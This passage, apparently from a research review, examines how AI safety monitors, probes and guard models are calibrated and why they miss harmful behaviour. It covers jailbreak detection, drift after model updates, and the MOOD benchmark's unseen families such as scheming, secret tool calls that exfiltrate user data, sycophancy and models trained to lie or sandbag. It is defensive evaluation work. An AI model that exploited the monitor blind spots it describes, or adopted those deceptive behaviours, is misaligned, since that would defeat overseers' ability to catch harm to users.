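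Other kinds of filter exceed their false-positive budgets by more. *CyberCane* (2026) set thresholds for phishing detectors on older email collections and tested them on mail from 2025. With a 1% budget, the three trained baselines had FPRs of 20% to 23%. Even with a threshold that allowed no false positives on the older mail, the best of them had an FPR of 8.9% on the newer mail. A safety margin meant to cover chance variation is far too small for a shift of this size.

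### What recalibration revealed about detection

Tehabsim and colleagues next set the thresholds on ToxicChat prompts and tested them on other ToxicChat prompts. MTK's realised FPR was then between 3.2% and 5.4%. Detection fell because many of the earlier detections had depended on the lenient threshold. The linear probe's mean TPR over the twelve families dropped from 88% to 68% on Llama-3 and from 77% to 40% on Vicuna. HiddenDetect on Mistral was an exception, with mean TPR rising from 4% to 9%, because its Dolly threshold had been too strict for ToxicChat.

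The results behind these averages are very uneven. The table shows MTK's AUROC and TPR for five of the families, under the researchers' labels, and the mean over all twelve.

| Family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA | 0.942, 11.4% | 0.918, 0.2% | 0.981, 100% | 0.850, 2.6% |
| Zulu | 0.902, 3.4% | 0.975, 75.2% | 0.958, 68.8% | 0.866, 10.8% |
| AutoDAN | 0.969, 93.6% | 0.984, 95.6% | 0.925, 10.8% | 0.961, 74.4% |
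| DrAttack | 0.922, 58.4% | 0.960, 86.2% | 0.928, 12.4% | 0.957, 78.8% |
| PAIR | 0.936, 76.8% | 0.956, 82.8% | 0.977, 90.6% | 0.939, 72.6% |
| Mean of twelve | 0.935, 57.0% | 0.962, 74.2% | 0.943, 60.8% | 0.912, 55.4% |

On Llama-3, MTK caught one of 500 SAA prompts, although its AUROC for SAA was 0.918. On average, an SAA prompt outscored about 92% of the benign prompts, but it had to outscore about 97% of them to raise an alarm. If the SAA scores had been as spread out as the benign ones, the equal-variance formula would give a TPR of about 55% at the realised FPR, but they bunched together just below the threshold.

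Bunching also makes the TPR jump with small changes in the threshold. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11.4% of SAA prompts at a realised FPR of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. These FPRs correspond to 27 and 38 false alarms on 500 harmless test prompts. A slightly different calibration sample could move the threshold across this gap, so the 11.4% is a poor guide to what another developer would measure. The researchers regard the miss on Llama-3 as stable.

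A low TPR can have two causes. In a ranking failure, the monitor does not score the harmful prompts above most benign ones. HiddenDetect had an AUROC of 0.090 for SAA on Llama-3, so no threshold would catch most of the harmful prompts without also flagging most benign ones. In an operating-point failure, the ranking is good overall, but the harmful scores stay below the few benign scores that determine the threshold, as with MTK on Llama-3. A developer can fix an operating-point failure by accepting more false alarms or by finding out which benign prompts score so high, but fixing a ranking failure requires a different score.

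Operating-point failures were common. In 11 of the 16 combinations of an internal monitor and a model, at least one family of 50 or more prompts had an AUROC of at least 0.85 but a TPR below 20%. Without SAA, the count falls only to nine.

With a 1% limit on false positives, the linear probe on Llama-3 had the highest mean TPR of any internal monitor, 41.6%, and a mean AUROC of 0.938. MTK on the same model had the highest mean AUROC in the study, 0.962, but a mean TPR of only 17.4%. Their realised FPRs were 0.4% and 0.6% respectively, or two and three false alarms on 500 prompts, so both thresholds were probably stricter than necessary. Even so, the gap between their TPRs is large, and ranking the two monitors by AUROC gives the wrong order at this limit.

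The text-only baseline showed the opposite pattern. Its mean AUROC was below 0.6 on every model, but at a 1% false-positive budget it caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore see it as a useful complement to the internal monitors.

The choice of reference prompts also affects which families MTK catches. The researchers replaced 200 of its 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA and set the threshold again. On Llama-3, the TPR for SAA rose from 0.2% to 100%, while the mean for the other eleven families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. On Mistral, the same change reduced the mean for the other families from 47.2% to 9.5% and also lowered detection of SAA. The table's 100% for SAA on Mistral owes much to a lucky random seed, since the median over 50 seeds was 30.3%. The published seed ranked first by mean AUROC on three models and second on the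 fourth.

ToxicChat and WildChat are only proxies for the traffic of any particular service, and WildChat's benign labels came from automated tools. Some results come from adapted versions of GradSafe and HiddenDetect, so the study does not establish which monitor is best. The confidence intervals cover only sampling within the twelve families, not performance on new ones. The TPR is measured on harmful-looking prompts, regardless of how the model would have answered. When the researchers read 40 replies that an automated judge had marked as harmful, only three met a stricter standard of actionable harm.

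### When the monitored model changes

The benign scores can shift even if users keep sending the same prompts, because an update to the model changes the activations that a probe reads. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on open models, set thresholds for a 1% FPR, and ran the same prompts through the updated models without changing the probes or thresholds.

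The FPR at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by more than half in one. In the worst case, moving from the base version of Mistral-7B to its instruction-tuned version raised the FPR from 1.01% to 15.12% and the TPR from 39.6% to 79.1%. In the comparison where the FPR fell by more than half, the TPR dropped from 73.8% to 36.5%. AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058. For most updates, the change in the mean and spread of the benign scores was enough to explain the new FPR, as in the two imaginary histograms.

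These counts probably overstate the risk from a routine update. Eight of the ten increases come from the first group of comparisons, in which Shire and Kim started from base models and gave the chat models plain text without their usual formatting. The FPR at least doubled in two of nine later updates, which were mostly between versions of chat models. Both also changed the input formatting or the model's configuration.

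### Recalibrating on deployment traffic

The remedy is to set the threshold on harmless prompts from the service where the monitor will run. In the tests by Tehabsim and colleagues, this brought the FPR close to the budget. Thresholds from ToxicChat and WildChat also worked better on each other's prompts than the Dolly threshold did, so before launch, real traffic from a similar service is a reasonable but inexact substitute.

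After a model update, the operator can run stored benign prompts through the new model and reset the threshold using their new scores. Shire and Kim found that this brought the average FPR back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target in all nine comparisons where they tried it. It does not restore the earlier TPR, which in the Mistral example was 39.6% before the update and 35.1% with the new threshold. The stored prompts must also come from the same population as current traffic.

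No calibration method removes the need to repeat this work. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) used conformal calibration to limit false alarms in email screening. With scores from one language model, the FPR fell from 4.0% to 0.8%, but recall also fell, from 93.8% to 87.5%. Like conformal risk control, the method requires exchangeable data, and Bista and colleagues leave its robustness to distribution shift to be tested.

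An operator also has to notice when recalibration is due. Labels seldom arrive in real time, so a monitor can go wrong for days or weeks without any visible error (Leong, 2026, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*). Leong detects drift without labels by comparing the distribution of recent scores with a stored reference. However, the drift alarm can also be wrong, and on mixed production traffic its false-alarm rate was 5.4 times too high until Leong recalibrated the alarm on representative data.

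General tests for a changed distribution also react to harmless changes. In Shire and Kim's first group of comparisons, which covered many layers, one such test detected 96.6% of the cases in which the FPR had doubled or halved, but it also raised an alarm in almost half of the others. Counting how many stored benign prompts exceeded the threshold detected 93.6% of the doubled or halved cases and raised a false alarm in about 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC detected 1.9%. For an operator who has stored prompts, the direct count is simpler and more informative.

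### Separate thresholds for known populations

If groups within the traffic have different benign scores, each group can have its own threshold. In the example with two histograms, thresholds of 2.326 and 3.326 would give both populations an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 50%. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) sets a separate threshold for each language in text classifiers that pass uncertain cases to a person. Its method guarantees a target rate within every language, but it requires knowing the language of each input and having some labelled examples per language.

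Language is easy to identify, but a service may not know which users belong to other groups, such as security engineers. Each group also needs enough benign cases of its own. At 95% confidence and a 1% false-positive limit, the minimum is 299 cases per group, so ten languages would need at least 2,990.

A monitor with the same FPR in every group can still be less useful to some groups than to others. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) reports a similar problem for a classifier that returns a set of possible labels. Setting a separate threshold for each language brought the share of sets containing the right label to between 91% and 96% in all of them. But the share of requests with a single label, which the system could handle automatically, ranged from 5% in Javanese to 61% in Japanese. English's lead over the lowest language on this measure grew from 30 to 51 percentage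 points. Similarly, a safety monitor that separates harmful from benign cases poorly in one language would catch few harmful cases there once its threshold was set to meet the FPR budget.

### Reporting the realised FPR for each benign slice

Developers who cannot recalibrate for every population can at least publish the realised FPR on several benign slices at one fixed threshold. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) does so for five datasets that include mathematics, programming and general questions. The slices should include harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. At thresholds carried over from other data, the main monitors in *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) blocked most of the harmless requests matched to harmful ones, although they blocked few requests on another benign benchmark. Another slice could cover a language absent from the training data, as the Swahili conversations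 of Feng and colleagues do.

Reports should also give the FPR separately by prompt length. Kramár and colleagues tested their Gemini probes on harmless coding prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens. One probe had an FPR of 1.12% on short prompts and 82.14% on these long ones. That probe adds up the highest token scores from several components, and a long prompt has many more tokens that could score high. The probe they selected for further study had an FPR of 1.23% on the long prompts.

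A low FPR on a slice is useful only if the monitor still detects harmful prompts of the same kind. A linear probe that averages over all tokens had an FPR of 0.5% on long benign prompts but missed 99% of long harmful ones, because a short harmful request hardly changes the average of so many tokens. Each benign slice should therefore have a matching harmful slice wherever the developer can build one.

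### Uncertain benign labels

All of these remedies need harmless cases from real traffic, and nobody can be sure which cases are harmless. If some harmful cases remain in the calibration set, they tend to get the highest scores and push the threshold up. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) finds that this can make the FPR much lower than intended and reduce detection substantially. If half of the calibration cases above a 1% threshold are harmful, the FPR is only about 0.5%, and the monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 catches 40% of harmful cases instead of 50%. When harmful cases in the test data are mislabeled as harmless, correct alarms count as false ones, so *SingProbe Technical Report* calls its figures "apparent" FPRs.

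Cleaning the data with another classifier can cause the opposite error. That classifier may also remove harmless cases that look dangerous, and those cases should determine the threshold. If it removed the ten highest-scoring harmless cases from a set of 1,000, a threshold set to give a 1% FPR on the remaining 990 would have a true FPR of about 2%.

Setting a threshold requires labels for only the highest-scoring cases. An operator with 10,000 unlabelled prompts and a 1% false-positive budget can read them from the highest score down until they find 101 harmless ones, then set the threshold at the 101st one's score. If harmful prompts are rare, the operator will have to read little more than a hundred prompts.

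When harm is rare, the share of all traffic that raises an alarm is also a good estimate of the realised FPR. In the first section's table, 10,079 of a million runs (1.008%) raised an alarm, and the FPR was 1%. When harmful cases are common relative to the budget, the estimate is too high, and a threshold adjusted to keep the alarm share constant becomes too strict. Shire and Kim simulated this kind of adjustment on traffic whose harmful share rose from 1% to 5% at a model update. In seven of nine comparisons, the FPR fell to between 12% and 31% of its target and the TPR to between 20% and 23%.

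Reviewers will also disagree about borderline prompts, such as a request for attack code from someone who claims to be testing their own server. An operator can calculate the threshold twice, counting the disputed cases first as harmless and then as harmful, and report the TPR and FPR at each threshold.

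## Harmful behaviour absent from the training data

A developer can recalibrate a monitor on harmless prompts from live traffic, but nobody has examples of a harmful behaviour that has not happened yet. The closest substitute is to leave some known harmful behaviours out of the training data and count how many cases of them the monitor still catches.

### Learning the marks of known harms

Training adjusts a monitor until its scores separate the harmful examples from the benign ones. The monitor can do this with any feature that differs between them, even one that has little to do with harm. If hostile wording appears in every harmful training conversation and in no benign one, a monitor that detects only hostility makes no training errors, but it will miss an assistant that harms its user politely.

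*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found shortcuts of this kind. Probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding four writing styles to the training data made the probes work on styles they had not seen. Some of the probes had also learned to detect the instruction to deceive, which usually accompanies deception, so they responded even when the model's answer happened to be correct.

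Guard models have a similar weakness. Developers usually train them on their own list of harms, and *RSafe* (2025) notes that such models often fail to recognise harmful content that the list does not cover.

Test data from the same sources as the training data cannot reveal the problem, because the same shortcuts work on both. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a classifier for malicious prompts had an AUROC of 0.996 in ordinary cross-validation but 0.912 on datasets kept entirely out of training. The equal-variance formula converts these AUROCs to TPRs of about 92% and 34% at 1% FPR.

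### Why commercial guard models are hard to test

Testing a monitor on unseen harm requires knowing what its training data contains. The very large safety datasets used to train commercial guard models may include the public test sets. *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, compared six public test sets with the classifier's training data and found 899 of one test set's 900 rows in it. The comparison only finds texts that are identical apart from capitals and spacing, so it would miss reworded copies.

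Writing new test cases helps only partly. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten public guard models. The most accurate one fell from 91.0% accuracy on public prompts to 33.8% on newly written ones. Young suspects that public test data had leaked into training, but there were only 145 new prompts, and they differed in kind from the public ones, so they may have been harder. Even good new test cases would not stay new for long, because developers would add them to the training data for the next guard models.

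### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues avoided both problems by controlling the training data. The tool-call and Swahili examples in the first section come from their benchmark, MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution). A monitor in MOOD may use only a pretrained language model and two training datasets, and the researchers excluded the tested behaviours from both datasets.

The main dataset contains 85,164 conversations labelled safe or unsafe. The researchers took prompts from an existing collection of conversations with assistants and had a language model answer them with a set level of harmful intent. A second model then scored how harmful each answer actually was, and that score determined the label. The other dataset contains about 534,000 general instruction-following examples.

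The models' pretraining data certainly included text about deception and insecure code. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe mainly from later training, so excluding a behaviour at that stage simulates an unforeseen one. The argument is reasonable, and the low recall on several families supports it.

The test data include 2,160 safe and 784 unsafe conversations of the familiar kind, plus seven unseen behaviour families. The last column of the table shows how often a language model judge found each family's defining property in a sample of the guard model's training data.

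| Family | What happens in the conversation | Cases | Matches in training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | The assistant answers a prompt designed to get around its safety training | 583 | 2.9% |
| Missing tools | The assistant invents a tool or hides a tool's failure | 1,458 | 1.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | The assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to email the user's data to someone | 1,488 | 0.7% |
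| Insecure code | The assistant writes code with security holes | 1,998 | 0.6% |
| Scheming | The assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful goal and a plan to hide it | 1,006 | 0.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | The assistant flatters the user instead of answering truthfully | 2,203 | 0.3% |
| Controlling | The assistant subtly steers the user towards self-damaging actions | 1,499 | 7.8% |

In the first four families, the prompts themselves are unfamiliar. The other three pair familiar prompts with unfamiliar kinds of reply.

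The matches come from a leakage audit in which the judge compared training and test conversations with a description of each family. Feng and colleagues attribute most of the training matches to mistakes by the judge. They also checked that the test families cannot be identified by length or reading difficulty. The audit is convincing for most families but less so for controlling behaviour. If 7.8% of the whole training set really matched that description, about 6,600 training conversations would contain controlling behaviour.

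The researchers set each monitor's threshold so that 1% of the 2,160 familiar safe conversations, about 21, score above it. They had no separate calibration set, but the resulting bias is small with this many conversations. The true FPR on such conversations is probably between about 0.6% and 1.5%.

### Recall on the unseen families

The main guard model was a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 that the researchers trained to classify conversations as safe or unsafe. It caught 90.8% of the familiar harmful conversations. Its recall on the unseen families of harmful behaviour ranged from 0.0% for insecure code to 82.7% for controlling behaviour.

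The published average of 38.8% covers eight test sets, including the familiar harm. The seven unseen families alone average 31.3%. Excluding the controlling-behaviour family, which has the most matches in the training data, lowers that average to 22.8%.

Recall averaged 57% for the three families with familiar prompts and 12% for the four with unfamiliar ones. One likely reason is that the unsafe training replies came from a model told to have harmful intentions, so they are fairly similar to scheming and controlling replies. The training data contains nothing that similar to insecure code.

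The guard model flagged none of the 1,998 insecure-code conversations, which is worse than guessing. A monitor that scored them no differently from familiar safe conversations would flag about 1%, or 20. The guard model also flagged only 0.6% of the missing-tool conversations, which fits the explanation that it had learned to treat function calls as a sign of safety.

Larger guard models did somewhat better on average, but not on the hardest families. Feng and colleagues trained six, with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. All six missed every case of insecure code, and none caught more than 0.9% of the missing-tool cases.

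Low recall at one threshold can mean that a monitor ranks an unfamiliar family badly, or that it ranks the family well but gives it lower scores. *Baszta* reports that an early version of its classifier had an AUROC of 0.94 for self-harm on an unfamiliar set of harmful prompts, but its average score on self-harm prompts there was 0.27, compared with 0.81 on familiar data. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore miss many prompts that the classifier ranks correctly.

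Lowering the threshold to suit the unfamiliar prompts can cause too many false positives. Because that Polish test set has no safe prompts, the thresholds the developers chose on it alone made a later version of the classifier flag every safe text in another dataset. With thresholds chosen on data that included safe text, the false-positive rate was 5.5%, but the average F1 over the five harm categories on the unfamiliar set fell from 0.70 to 0.50.

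### Adding anomaly detectors

A guard model can work with an anomaly detector, which scores how much a conversation differs from the training data, regardless of whether it is harmful. Feng and colleagues tested two main detectors. The perplexity detector is a language model trained to predict safe conversations token by token, and it gives high scores to text it predicts poorly. The Mahalanobis detector measures how far a conversation's activations lie from those of safe training conversations.

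If x is the vector of activations for a new conversation, μ the average vector for safe conversations and Σ their covariance matrix, the Mahalanobis distance is

distance = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

The covariance matrix makes the distance depend on how much variation is normal in each direction. Suppose safe activations vary independently in two directions, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. A conversation that lies 10 units from the average has a distance of 1 if it differs only in the first direction, and 10 if it differs only in the second.

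The researchers add the anomaly score, multiplied by a weight λ, to the guard model's score, then reset the threshold for a 1% FPR. They choose the largest λ that does not reduce recall on familiar harm, so they need no examples of the unseen families. The table shows recall for the 9B guard model alone and with each detector.

| Test set | Guard model | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
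|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar harm | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
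| Average of all eight | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |
| Average of the seven unseen | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

With both detectors, average recall rose by about 7 percentage points across all eight sets and about 8 points across the unseen families. Jailbreaks accounted for more than two fifths of the gain. Recall on the tool families and insecure code stayed close to zero.

The perplexity detector fails on the tool families because it averages over all tokens, so a short lie about a tool can go undetected in an otherwise ordinary conversation. In a conversation of 500 tokens with a typical perplexity of 5, ten tokens that report a failed tool call with a perplexity of 100 raise the average to only 6.9. If 100 tokens of flattery have a perplexity of 30, the average rises to 10.

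The Mahalanobis detector works better on those families, but its results depend on which activations it uses. The guard model's last-token activations gave the average of 44.8%, while five other choices of model and averaging method gave 39.3% to 40.6%. The researchers compared these choices on the unseen families, so the 44.8% may be an overestimate. However, the same activations also gave the highest recall on familiar harm, though by only 0.2 points, so a developer without access to the unseen families might also have chosen them.

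The gain is also much smaller when fewer false alarms are allowed. At an FPR of 2%, the Mahalanobis detector raised the average detection rate across the eight sets from 44.1% to 56.3%, but at an FPR of 0.5%, the average rose only from 33.7% to 34.9%.

Two other methods helped less. Taking the highest score from five guard models gave an average of 37.1%, slightly below that of a single guard model, because the five tended to make the same mistakes. In the other method, instruction-following models rated each conversation from 0 to 100. Five of the six models caught nothing at a 1% FPR, not even familiar harm. They probably gave the highest rating to more than 1% of the safe conversations. Because an alarm required a score strictly above the threshold, staying within a 1% FPR would then have meant setting the threshold at the highest rating, which no conversation could exceed.

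Feng and colleagues claim that a small guard model with anomaly detectors outperforms one twenty times its size, which holds for the Qwen2.5 models but not for Gemma 2. The 1.5B Qwen2.5 combination averaged 36.7%, compared with 36.0% for the 32B guard model alone. The 2B Gemma 2 combination reached 34.8%, compared with 40.4% for the 27B guard model alone.

### False alarms on unfamiliar benign data

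An anomaly detector raises alarms on unusual conversations whether or not they are harmful. The benchmark measures these false alarms on its 500 safe conversations in Swahili, using the thresholds that gave a 1% FPR on familiar safe data.

| Monitor | FPR on Swahili |
|---|---|
| Guard model | 0.0% |
| Guard model with perplexity | 10.9% |
| Guard model with Mahalanobis | 98.4% |
| Guard model with both | 97.8% |
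| Guard model with Mahalanobis, after adding 20 Swahili examples | 7.6% |

If 2% of a service's benign traffic were in Swahili, the Mahalanobis combination would have an overall FPR of about 2.9%, almost three times its budget. Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the detector's reference data would lower this to about 1.1%. With those conversations added, average recall on the harmful test sets stayed at 44.8%.

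The repair takes little effort, but it works only for a population that the developer has noticed. Swahili speakers would still get between seven and eight times as many false alarms as the budget allows. The test also has no harmful Swahili conversations, so it cannot show whether the repaired detector would catch them. The guard model's FPR of 0.0% is ambiguous for the same reason, since a monitor that cannot understand Swahili might flag no Swahili conversations, harmful or harmless.

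A single benign slice also can't show why recall improved. The detectors may have flagged many jailbreaks for their unusual format. If so, they would also flag harmless prompts in equally unusual formats. Testing this would require a harmless counterpart for each family, such as secure code to compare with insecure code.

### More varied training data

Commercial guard models are trained on far more kinds of harm than the MOOD training set contains, and that variety alone might teach them to recognise new kinds. Feng and colleagues tested this by adding some of the seven families to the training data and measuring recall on the others.

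Some families of harmful behaviour resemble each other, which complicates tests on behaviour absent from the training data. After training on hidden tool calls, the 9B guard model caught 28.4% of missing-tool cases, up from 0.6%, but it may have improved only because both families involve tools.

The researchers therefore compared two arrangements that benefit equally from such resemblances. For the "union", they trained separate guard models, each with one added family, and counted a case as caught if any of the six models not trained on its family flagged it. For "all-but-one", they trained a single guard model on the six other families together. If all-but-one catches clearly more cases, the model must have learned something from the combination that models did not learn from any single family.

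| Family tested | Original guard model | Union | All-but-one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |

All-but-one did much better on scheming and hidden tool calls, but about the same or worse on most other families. The improvement on scheming appeared in all six guard models. The improvement on hidden tool calls appeared in all three Gemma models but was absent or tiny in the Qwen models. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on variety alone.

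The comparison gives the union an advantage, however, because each of its six guard models has an FPR of 1%. Together they may flag from 1% to 6% of familiar safe conversations, while the all-but-one model is held to 1%. The all-but-one model's large gains on scheming and hidden tool calls are therefore stronger evidence for variety than they appear, and the near ties are weak evidence against it.

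Varied training examples also improved recall more than the anomaly detectors did. Across the seven families, all-but-one averaged 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard model with both detectors. Part of that gain comes from related families, which a truly new harm might not have. But real harms are often related to others, so collecting varied examples still seems worthwhile. The benefit has limits, though, as even the best of the six all-but-one models caught only 10.2% of insecure code.

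### Lies on instruction and lies from training

A behaviour can also be unfamiliar because of how the model acquired it. Researchers usually build lie detectors using models that lie because a prompt tells them to, but a model that learned to lie during training is a greater worry. Cooney and colleagues, who also found the calibration error described earlier, tested four detectors on both kinds of model.

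The Apollo probe uses the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activations at its yes-or-no answer to a question about whether it lied. A third detector classifies the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions posed after the reply. The fourth is a language model that reads the whole transcript, including the chain of thought, and rates its confidence that the model lied.

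For prompted lying, the researchers used trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. They then added one of 64 prompts that encourage honesty or one of 64 that induce lying, which produced about 5,000 cases.

The trained lying comes from 13 "model organisms", which are models trained to have a hidden behaviour. Some falsely deny knowing the user's gender, while others invent citations or deliberately do badly on mathematics questions in English. Each organism reasons about its behaviour in its chain of thought but denies it in its reply.

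The researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the TPR and the true-negative rate, so guessing scores 0.5. The table shows medians. Prompted lying was measured on the same base models from which the organisms were made.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
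| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The two probes have the same median AUROC on trained lying but different balanced accuracies, so part of the difference comes from where their thresholds fell. The researchers set all three thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies from another dataset. Under the equal-variance formula, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.75 catches about 9% of lies at 1% FPR, which gives a balanced accuracy of 0.54. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 is therefore roughly what a strict threshold would produce, and does not mean its scores contain no information.

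To find out whether training or the type of lie caused the decline, Cooney and colleagues prompted a model without that training to hide the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they fail on this type of lie even when a prompt produces it. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its decline on the trained versions. This check covered only one hidden behaviour and one base model.

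More varied training examples did not reliably improve the Apollo probe. On prompted lying, its median balanced accuracy across all the models tested fell from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one of the two base models behind the organisms and fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for the other.

The language model that reads the chain of thought did best on trained lying, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. This is partly because the researchers verified the organisms' hidden beliefs by looking for them in the chain of thought and removing outputs that showed no clear sign of them, which favours a detector that reads the same text. A model that does not write down its intentions would be harder to catch.

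### Familiar harm in unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can miss even a harm it was trained to detect when the input has a different form. In their Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues trained probes on short requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested them on similar requests placed in very long prompts. The table gives the share of attacks missed. "Rewritten" means that another language model had reworded a short attack.

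| Monitor | Short | Long | Multi-turn | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Probe selected for further study | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

The attention probe averages its token scores using learned weights, so even heavily weighted tokens can have little effect on the average in a long prompt. Suppose ten harmful tokens each have a weight of 2,981 and every other token has a weight of 1. The harmful tokens make up 97% of the total weight when there are 1,000 other tokens, but only 3% when there are 900,000.

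Training on long prompts solved this problem but multiplied the training cost by 22. The selected probe performed similarly after training only on shorter prompts. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average as its score, so the rest of the prompt cannot dilute the score of a harmful passage.

The improvement from this design change did not carry over to other shifts. The selected probe still missed about a quarter of multi-turn attacks and over two fifths of rewritten ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed fewer of both, but it also missed them much more often than short attacks. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and varied training data.

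Validation data are also a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained each probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data, which contained only short prompts. The attention probe selected this way had a weighted test error of 3.5%, barely better than the median of 3.8%, while the version that did best on the test had an error of 1.8%. Some of that version's lead is luck, but the researchers could not tell from short prompts which versions would work well on long ones.

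The researchers also checked the long prompts for leakage. Of 2,147 long attack prompts, 1,711 contained a request that matched the short training data, so they excluded these from the clean test. Including them would have mixed unfamiliar length with familiar requests.

### Uncertain labels in unfamiliar slices

A monitor may also have low recall on an unfamiliar slice because some of the labels are wrong. New kinds of harm lack settled definitions, and researchers often generate the examples with a language model, which does not always produce the behaviour they asked for.

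In the MOOD audit, 92.8% of the sampled test conversations in the controlling family matched the family's description. If the rest are harmless, a perfect monitor would have a recall of only 92.8%, so the guard model's 89.7% recall with both detectors may be close to the maximum. One conversation in the sycophancy family contains only a plain reply about a recipe for parmesan puffs. Feng and colleagues list it as a failure of their judge, which detected no flattery, but the judge appears to be right. Such conversations seem rare in that family, since every one sampled in the main audit matched the family's description.

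Sometimes the label depends on what the monitor is supposed to judge. In one jailbreak example, the user makes a harmful request, asking how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, but the assistant gives a harmless reply that only describes how such systems normally work.

Lies are even harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model believes it is false. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they supposedly conceal. A model trained to deny knowing a secret may have learned only to produce the denial, without believing it is false.

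They also examined a public test set in which a model counts as lying if it answers a question about a hazardous subject correctly in harmless contexts but wrongly in a harmful one. A check of the answers by a language model contradicted 34% of the "lie" labels and 13% of the "honest" labels. If all the contradicted "lies" were honest answers, a perfect detector would catch only 66% of the supposed lies and have a balanced accuracy of 0.83, even with no false alarms. The checker makes mistakes too, but manual spot checks of the underlying questions found a similarly high error rate.

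The new organisms reduce this doubt but do not remove it. The researchers tested whether the hidden beliefs affected behaviour in tasks unlike the training examples, such as translating a sentence into French, where the grammar depends on the speaker's gender. The organisms based on the two Qwen models acted on the gender they had been trained to assume in 60% and 78% of cases. Scores below 100% were expected because some answers do not require the belief. Even so, some labels may be wrong.

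Rewriting an attack can also change its label, because the new version may no longer ask for anything harmful. Kramár and colleagues therefore kept a rewritten prompt only if a language model judged Gemini's reply to it harmful. They still suspect labelling errors explain some misses on jailbreaks. Developers can estimate the effect by reading a random sample of missed cases in each unfamiliar slice and reporting recall with and without the disputed ones.

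## How averages across domains hide failures

Most evaluations summarise all their slices in one number, which can be high even when the monitor fails almost completely on one slice. Tehabsim and colleagues measured a mean TPR of 74.2% for MTK on Llama-3, but MTK caught only 0.2% of one family included in that mean. A single number can also hide a wide spread. In Feng and colleagues' results, recall averages 38.8% but ranges from 0.0% to 90.8% across test sets.

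### Four summaries of the same slices

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of harmful cases in each of nine domains and 5% in a tenth. The macro-average, which counts every domain equally, is (9 × 95% + 5%) / 10 = 86%. A reader who sees only this figure would probably assume the monitor misses about one in seven harmful cases in every domain.

The macro-average is one of four common summaries, and each suits a different question.

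| Summary | Calculation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled metric | Compute the metric once on all cases together | How well does one score work on this mix of domains? |
| Macro-average | Compute it in each domain, then take the plain mean | How well does the monitor work in a typical domain? |
| Size-weighted average | Compute it in each domain, then weight by number of cases | How well does it work in the domain of a typical case? |
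| Worst slice | Compute it in each domain, then take the lowest value | How badly does it do in any domain tested? |

At one shared threshold, the pooled TPR equals the average of the domains' TPRs weighted by their numbers of harmful cases. If the nine good domains have 200 harmful cases each and the bad one has 20, the monitor catches 1,711 of 1,820 cases, or 94%. If the bad domain has 2,000 harmful cases instead, the pooled TPR is 48%. In both tests, the macro-average is 86% and the worst slice is 5%.

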